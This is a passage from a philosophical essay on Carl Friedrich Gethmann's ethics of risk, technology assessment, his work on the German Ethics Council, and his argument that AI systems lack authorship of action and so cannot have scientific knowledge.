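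He also conceded in 1993 that people do not choose freely when psychological or social pressure, or tradition, determines how they live. Much of what looks like a chosen way of life is determined in this way. A commuter without a bus service hardly chooses to drive, and a tenant may live next to a chemical works because the rent is low. If their behaviour counted as consent, people with the fewest alternatives would have the weakest claim to protection.

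Risks also add up. Wagner quotes a chain of reasoning by Barbara Skorupinski and Konrad Ott in which a smoker has to accept carcinogens in the environment, then traffic, then large industrial plants, and so on without end. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that this type of argument would let nuclear plants relax their safety rules if risks rose in other industries. Gethmann answered that he compares single options, not a person's total exposure. This is true of a choice between an old plant and a safer new one, but Wagner rightly notes that it does not fit the 1987 argument, which uses one risk to justify adding another. A hundred installations, each as risky as driving in the example above, would all pass the test, but together they would give the woman about a 1 in 200 chance of dying each year. The principle therefore needs an upper limit on total risk, which it does not supply.

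Gethmann has more to offer on unequal distribution. In an essay of 2000 he added four rules:

- People should be ready to take on risks similar to those they have already accepted or imposed on others.
- Those who carry a risk should share in the gains as far as possible.
- Decisions should give the greatest relative advantage to those who have so far gained least.
- Whoever profits should be able to compensate the others, as far as possible, if harm occurs.

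Under these rules, the industrialist would owe the people of the Ruhr a share of his profits and a fund for damage to their health. The town with the repository would have a similar claim. Gethmann also discusses a model by the American lawyer Charles Fried, in which people contribute to an account when they impose a risk on someone and draw on it when someone imposes a risk on them. Risks are distributed justly when the accounts balance between each pair of people. Gethmann admits that such models are idealised and that the rules are hard to apply to a whole society. They still correct the consistency principle on an important point, because under them it matters who profits from a risk as well as how large it is.

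Gethmann's method is harder to apply when probabilities are unknown, because it multiplies probability by harm. For single events, he starts from subjective expectations, but nobody has observed a repository for ten thousand years. If the estimate of 1 in 10 million is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the repository is twice as risky as driving, and the argument fails. Anton Leist and Peter Schaber, whose work on energy Wagner discusses, therefore propose choosing the energy source whose worst outcome is least bad. They do not recommend this rule for every decision, because it can rule out a large gain to avoid a small loss, but it seems safer when the harm is irreversible. They are also stricter about people who do not use the electricity, such as those across a border, and ask for their agreement, usually through negotiation.

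### Experts and citizens

Most residents cannot check an estimate of 1 in 10 million, so they have to trust whoever made it. Participatory technology assessment tries to give them a say. In a consensus conference, for example, a group of citizens questions experts and writes its own report. The Stuttgart academy whose offer Gethmann had declined also worked closely with groups affected by a technology.

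In *Participatory technology assessment*, Gethmann (2002) raised "some critical questions" about this approach. His theory of risk gives two grounds for scepticism. First, the agreement of a citizens' panel is a form of acceptance, which he considers a poor guide to what is reasonable. Second, people need not be present for others to take account of them. In 1993 he pointed out that consent can be given through delegation or representation. Where nobody can hold a real discussion with those affected, a "fictive discourse" replaces it, like the indirect discourses of his later ethics.

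The main defence of participation comes from Jürgen Habermas. He rejected a "decisionistic" model, in which politicians set the goals and scientists supply the means, and a "technocratic" one, in which expertise replaces political debate. In *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, Hennen (2012) adopts Habermas's third model, in which scientists and politicians examine goals and means together, relying on an informed public. On this view, assessment without any participation misses its purpose. Hennen also cites studies in which lay people used expert knowledge rationally to form their own positions, and sometimes changed their minds. This weakens Gethmann's first ground, because a panel that has weighed the evidence offers more than an opinion poll.

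Hennen admits that such panels rarely have a visible effect on political decisions, but says the same of independent scientific advice. In a comparison of 16 procedures, the panels received more attention when interest groups had not yet taken firm positions and when the organiser had a defined advisory role, for example to a parliament. In *Technology assessment and ethics*, published in the same journal volume as Gethmann's article, Skorupinski and Ott (2002) want to combine participation with ethical argument. Grunwald, who worked with Gethmann on the 1996 survey, later took a similar direction. In *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte quote him as saying in 2019 that technology assessment is "obliged to democracy", specifically a strong or deliberative kind.

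The charge of rule by experts is only partly fair to the Akademie. Its groups made recommendations, left the decisions to others, and published their reasons for anyone to criticize. But the Akademie chose the questions and the experts, and in a fictive discourse the experts also supply their opponents' arguments. A farmer may know something about the local groundwater that none of the experts thought to ask about. Gethmann can consistently welcome her as a source of arguments while denying that the panel's vote justifies the result. In 2004 he conceded that technology assessors had for many years paid too little attention to communication with decision makers and the public.

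### Duties to distant generations

Future generations can appear only in a fictive discourse. Gethmann had worked on responsibility to them since the early 1990s. With the philosopher Georg Kamp, he distinguished whether a duty exists from how strongly it binds. The duty extends to all future generations, because any cut-off date would be arbitrary. It binds less strongly the more distant the generation, because people know less about what those descendants will need and what present actions will bring about.

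This differs from the discounting that economists apply to future costs. At 3 per cent a year, a death in 500 years counts for less than a two-millionth of a death today, however certain it is. For Gethmann and Kamp, the harm itself does not shrink just because it lies in the future. Leist and Schaber are more demanding, since they give future people the same right to well-being as those now alive. The two positions are compatible if people with equal rights can be owed duties of unequal strength, but in practice present interests will often outweigh a weaker duty.

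Radioactive waste is a difficult case for the graded view. Physicists know how long the material will stay dangerous, so ignorance weakens this duty less than it weakens other duties to distant generations. Gethmann and Kamp wrote *Radioactive Waste* (2011) with five colleagues, including the radiation biologist Christian Streffer and the risk sociologist Ortwin Renn. The group recommends disposal deep underground and assigns the task to the generations that have used nuclear power, instead of leaving the waste in surface stores for their descendants to guard.

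## Ethics advice and the use of AI in research

### The Deutscher Ethikrat

Gethmann joined the Deutscher Ethikrat in December 2013, after years of writing about expert advice to politicians. The council began work in 2008 and has its own law, which is rare among national ethics councils. The law, as read out at a plenary session (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2019), requires the council to follow the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that research raises, and the likely consequences for individuals and society, especially in the life sciences. Its 26 members represent scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, economic and legal concerns.

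The Bundestag, the German parliament, proposes half of the members of the German Ethics Council, and the federal government proposes the other half. The president of the Bundestag appoints them for four years and can reappoint them once. Members may not sit in a parliament or a government. They can take up a topic on their own initiative or at the request of the Bundestag or the government. Members who disagree with an opinion can explain why in the published text. According to Gethmann, the federal government proposed him. He began a second term in 2017 and left in 2021. From May 2016 he also sat on the ethics council of the Max Planck Society, a large organisation for basic research.

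### Ethics, morals and expertise

It is less obvious what politicians can ask a philosopher than what they can ask a virologist, since most people have moral convictions and do not think they need an expert to correct them. Gethmann lists two essays on this problem. The title of the first, from 2009, pairs "professional ethics" with the "morality of citizens", and the second, from 2020, is about ethical advice from ethics councils. In January 2022 the magazine *Cicero* printed an interview with him under a headline about a confusion of morals and ethics.

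Gethmann's protoethics distinguishes morals from ethics. Morals are the rules by which a person or group actually lives. Ethics examines whether a demand can be justified to everyone it affects, including people with other morals. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, refuse blood transfusions as part of their morals. As long as an adult refuses only for herself, others have little reason to object. But parents who refuse a transfusion for their child make a demand on the child and the doctors. An appeal to scripture gives a doctor who does not share their faith no reason to comply, so the parents need an argument that does not depend on that faith.

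On this theory, an ethicist's expertise resembles a logician's. She can spell out what a demand presupposes, find invalid steps in the argument for it, and ask whether its defenders would accept it if they had to comply with it themselves. She can also show people what their existing commitments require. But she cannot claim a better conscience or a special source of moral knowledge, because Gethmann rejects both moral facts and the intuition of values.

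As in the debate about animals, someone first has to decide who counts as affected. Disputes about embryo research are mostly about this question, and skill in argument does not resolve it.

The law on the council also only partly fits Gethmann's account. It expects members to represent concerns, but for Gethmann an argument counts the same whoever makes it. The two ideas are compatible if representation serves to collect arguments, since a theologian or a doctor may raise an objection that nobody else would think of. They conflict when members vote, because on Gethmann's theory a 14 to 12 vote gives parliament no better reason to act than a 12 to 14 vote would. When the council is divided, the useful part of its opinion is the reasons given on each side.

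### Three opinions from his term

The council's *Big Data und Gesundheit* (2017) dealt with large collections of health data. German data protection relied on collecting as little data as possible and using it only for a purpose fixed in advance. Researchers who search for unexpected patterns cannot name their purpose so precisely. The council proposed "data sovereignty", the idea that people should be able to control what happens to their data after releasing it. Patients could decide on each use separately, consent once to a range of uses, or leave the decision to a trustee. They could also donate their data to medical research without a narrow purpose.

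In his own published work, Gethmann is concerned with what happens to patients when others apply research results to them. In a chapter of a volume with colleagues, he warns against "statistical collectivism". For example, a bank may refuse a loan because of the street where the applicant lives. The bank gains across many customers even if it misjudges this one, but she alone bears the consequences of the mistake. In medicine, such a mistake can kill the patient. Gethmann also imagines a finding that musical people have stomach cancer more often. A doctor could infer almost nothing from this about an individual musical patient. Group statistics can help a doctor decide which diagnosis to check first, but Gethmann does not accept them as the sole basis for treatment.

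The second opinion, *Robotik für gute Pflege* (2020), is about robots in nursing care. In its newsletter, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2020) valued them more for improving care than for making up for a shortage of staff. Robots can help people stay independent or recover lost abilities, and they can take over heavy or repetitive work from nurses and relatives. The council wanted robots to supplement human attention, not replace it, and opposed their use against the will of patients or carers. The robotics group at the Europäische Akademie had asked in 2001 whether robots should do nursing at all, while the council in 2020 discussed the conditions for using them.

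In May 2020 Jens Spahn, the health minister, asked whether people who had recovered from Covid-19 should receive a document that exempted them from restrictions. In September the council advised against such immunity certificates for the time being, because nobody knew how reliable immunity was or how long it lasted. If this uncertainty disappeared, half of the members would have allowed certificates step by step and for particular purposes, such as visits to a nursing home, while the other half would still have rejected them.

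Gethmann's tests support arguments both for and against immunity certificates. Danger to others cannot justify keeping a visitor from her dying father if she cannot infect anyone. But if employers prefer immune staff, a cleaner who needs the work has a reason to catch the disease deliberately, and a rule that puts her under that pressure is hard to defend from her position. On the day the council published its opinion, a health news agency carried an item by Gethmann on immunity certificates. The entry in his publication list does not show which half of the council he belonged to, and the list records no dissent from the opinions on data and robots.

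### The vaccination interviews

Gethmann commented on vaccination several times in the following months. He lists an interview with the *Siegener Zeitung* in July 2021 on whether Germany needed compulsory vaccination, and one with Deutsche Welle that September on the "2G" rule, which admitted only vaccinated or recovered people to certain places. In October the footballer Joshua Kimmich said he had not been vaccinated because he was waiting for long-term studies. The *Siegener Zeitung* then interviewed Gethmann under the headline "What Kimmich says is simply not true". In January 2022 the pharmacy magazine *Apotheken Umschau* followed with "When voluntary is not enough".

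These headlines do not establish that he supported a general obligation. Someone can reject Kimmich's claim about the evidence without wanting to compel anyone, and editors often choose the headlines.

His consistency principle provides part of an argument for compulsory vaccination, since someone who accepts greater risks for smaller benefits cannot refuse a vaccine as too dangerous. As with the waste repository, the argument does not apply to people who take few risks. Parliament would also need to know how far vaccination protects other people and whether milder measures would work as well.

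### The study of AI in research

From June 2018 to December 2020, while he was on the council, Gethmann chaired a group on digital work in research. Its eight members came from computer science, law, ergonomics, philosophy and technology assessment. They met every month or two and questioned outside experts from medicine, physics, climate research and other fields. The resulting book, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung*, reflects the state of knowledge in January 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT. The council's opinion on AI, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), appeared after Gethmann had left and is not his work.

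The group compared AI with the microscope and the telescope, which also changed research, but found the comparison too simple. An optician can explain how a lens produces an image, but a system that learns from data adjusts itself in ways that even its developers find hard to follow. The group therefore called it an "instrument of second order". The group expected researchers to rely less on causal explanation and more on patterns that allow predictions. Other scientists would then find it harder to check results or to notice distortions in them.

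Most of its recommendations respond to this problem. Gethmann and his colleagues want researchers to make their data accessible, name their methods of calculation and disclose the technical standards built into their systems. They ask for more support for explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of such systems intelligible. They recommend that every project using AI include someone with expertise in computer science, and that researchers be required to take training courses. They also want clearer data protection rules for publicly funded research, and cite the council's 2017 opinion in support of new rules on research data. They ask funders not to disadvantage disciplines that produce little data.

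One recommendation is that researchers should continue to see their research as their own work. The scientists in an accompanying survey mostly welcomed AI as relief from administrative routine. The group was more worried that researchers would become careless and trust results they could not examine.

### The argument from authorship of action

Gethmann wrote the third chapter, on whether AI can replace people in research, by himself. Its central term is authorship of action (*Handlungsurheberschaft*), which means being the one who performs an act and can be asked to answer for it. He had used the term since at least 2003, when the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy debated free will and he spoke on authorship and the findings of neuroscience. In the title of a 2012 essay, he proposed discussing authorship in place of free will. The chapter applies the idea to machines:

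1. To know something is to be able to justify it to anyone who doubts it.
2. As in protologic, whoever asserts something undertakes to support it if an addressee has doubts.
3. Giving an undertaking is different from describing one. "I promise to visit you tomorrow" commits the speaker, while "someone promises to visit you tomorrow" at most reports a commitment.
4. Only a being with authorship of action can commit itself in this way.
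5. Technical devices do not have authorship of action.
6. They therefore cannot assert, doubt or agree, and so cannot have scientific knowledge. They can only help people who do.

The definition of knowledge in the first step replaces a more familiar one, on which a person knows something if she is convinced of it and it is the case. Gethmann objects that "convinced" is no clearer than "know". He also thinks that "it is the case" presupposes a reality independent of every procedure for finding out about it. He counts a statement as true only if there is a procedure by which anyone could in principle establish it. Taken literally, his definition of knowledge is too strict, since nobody can justify a theorem to a young child. It has to be restricted to people who know the language and follow the rules of argument.

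He supports the fourth step with a theory of action. An observer can describe an action from outside as the effect of causes, but the person who acts experiences it as an attempt to achieve a purpose. Gethmann holds that the outside description cannot replace this perspective. Critics object that a person who starts something new would break the chain of physical causes. He answers that physicists presuppose that every event has a cause and did not discover this by observation. An action can also be new in one respect and have causes in another.

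The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which Gethmann illustrates with the example of wrong directions. When a passer-by gives wrong directions, people blame or correct him. If a navigation device makes the same mistake, they complain to the seller and have the device repaired or replaced. Nobody accuses it of breaking a promise or puts it on trial. Gethmann adds that engineers set the rules by which a device operates, so "autonomous" is at best a metaphor, even for a device that learns.

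The example of the promise does not prove this step, because it shows that making a promise differs from reporting one, but not which beings can make one. The example of the navigation device describes how people treat machines now, which could change. Lawyers already discuss "e-persons", which would be liable for damage as companies are. Gethmann's account of argument even allows a collective to be a proponent or opponent, although he elsewhere makes a living body a condition of knowledge and a company has no body. He could reply that a company consists of people who can answer for it. A machine's owners can answer for the machine too, but then the owners make the assertion.

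In 2023 Gethmann published an essay on whether voice assistants talk with us. Its subtitle refers to intelligent technology in people's surroundings and to conflicts between norms. By the standard of the 2022 chapter, an assistant that says "I will wake you at seven" has not made a promise. If the alarm fails, the owner may have a claim against the manufacturer, but she has no reason to feel let down by the assistant. The assistant would then be unable to talk with her in the sense that includes answering for what one has said, though it does talk with her in the looser sense of responding to her questions.

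### Predictions about ability

The argument from authorship would hold for a machine of any ability. Gethmann's group also did not expect "strong AI" that could replace researchers in the foreseeable future. Gethmann granted that machines can surpass people in partial functions such as memory, but he thought that research as a whole needs abilities that no fixed procedure can supply.

One of his reasons is that justification involves a search. A proponent has to find premises that her opponent accepts and a rule that leads from them to her claim. Mathematicians also have to search for a proof, even when they know in advance that one exists. Gethmann contrasts this search, which he calls heuristic, with running an algorithm, and adds that somebody must first decide what an algorithm is for. He also cites Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves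 some true statements unproved. Gethmann takes this as a limit on what algorithms can produce.

Gödel's theorem does not give people an advantage over machines. A mathematician can recognise the unproved statement as true only if she assumes that the system is consistent, and a machine can work with the same assumption. A program can also search heuristically by trying a line of proof, rating it as unpromising and switching to another.

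His other reasons come from the philosophy of science. More than one theory can always fit the same observations. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory, the instrument or a background assumption. Scientists decide between these possibilities by drawing on analogy, experience and how well the result fits with other theories. Gethmann concludes that the testing of hypotheses cannot be left to computers. He also rejects the suggestion that patterns in large amounts of data make theories unnecessary. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse from laws, while a forecast of rain, in his account, rests on past data and always leaves some uncertainty. To find causes, scientists have to intervene in nature through experiments, which he understands as purposeful action.

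These are good reasons to doubt that research follows a single recipe. They do not show that only people can exercise judgement where no recipe applies, and by the end of 2026 the evidence was strongly against that claim. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof ever since. Finding one required the kind of search that Gethmann had contrasted with algorithms. The proof therefore refuted his point about the search, though not his point about purposes, since a human being had posed the question.

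### Who answers for a result

The claim about authorship needs a different test, and the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have in effect provided one. Every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they have to show that a person can explain the result. This is close to what Gethmann's group meant by asking researchers to see themselves as authors.

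The rule shows that scientists want someone to answer for a paper, but not that a machine could never do so. Gethmann's own definition of knowledge creates a difficulty here, because it requires the ability to justify a claim to those who doubt it. If an AI system states and proves a theorem, replies to every objection and corrects a faulty step when a reader points it out, it appears to meet the definition, and may do so better than the professor who submits the paper. The fact that nobody can blame or punish the system seems irrelevant to whether it knows the theorem.

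Judging by the chapter, Gethmann would probably reply that the system produces sentences people can use as a justification, but does not itself justify anything. Justifying a claim means standing by it, and a person who does so has something to lose if the claim turns out to be false. This reply makes responsibility part of knowledge. That is a defensible use of the word, but it no longer settles whether a university needs people to find results or only to answer for them.

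It also implies that if a professor signs and submits a correct proof by an AI system but cannot explain it, she does not know the theorem, because she cannot justify it. The system does not know the theorem either, because it is not an author. Anyone could then check the proof, but nobody would know that the theorem was true until someone had worked through it.
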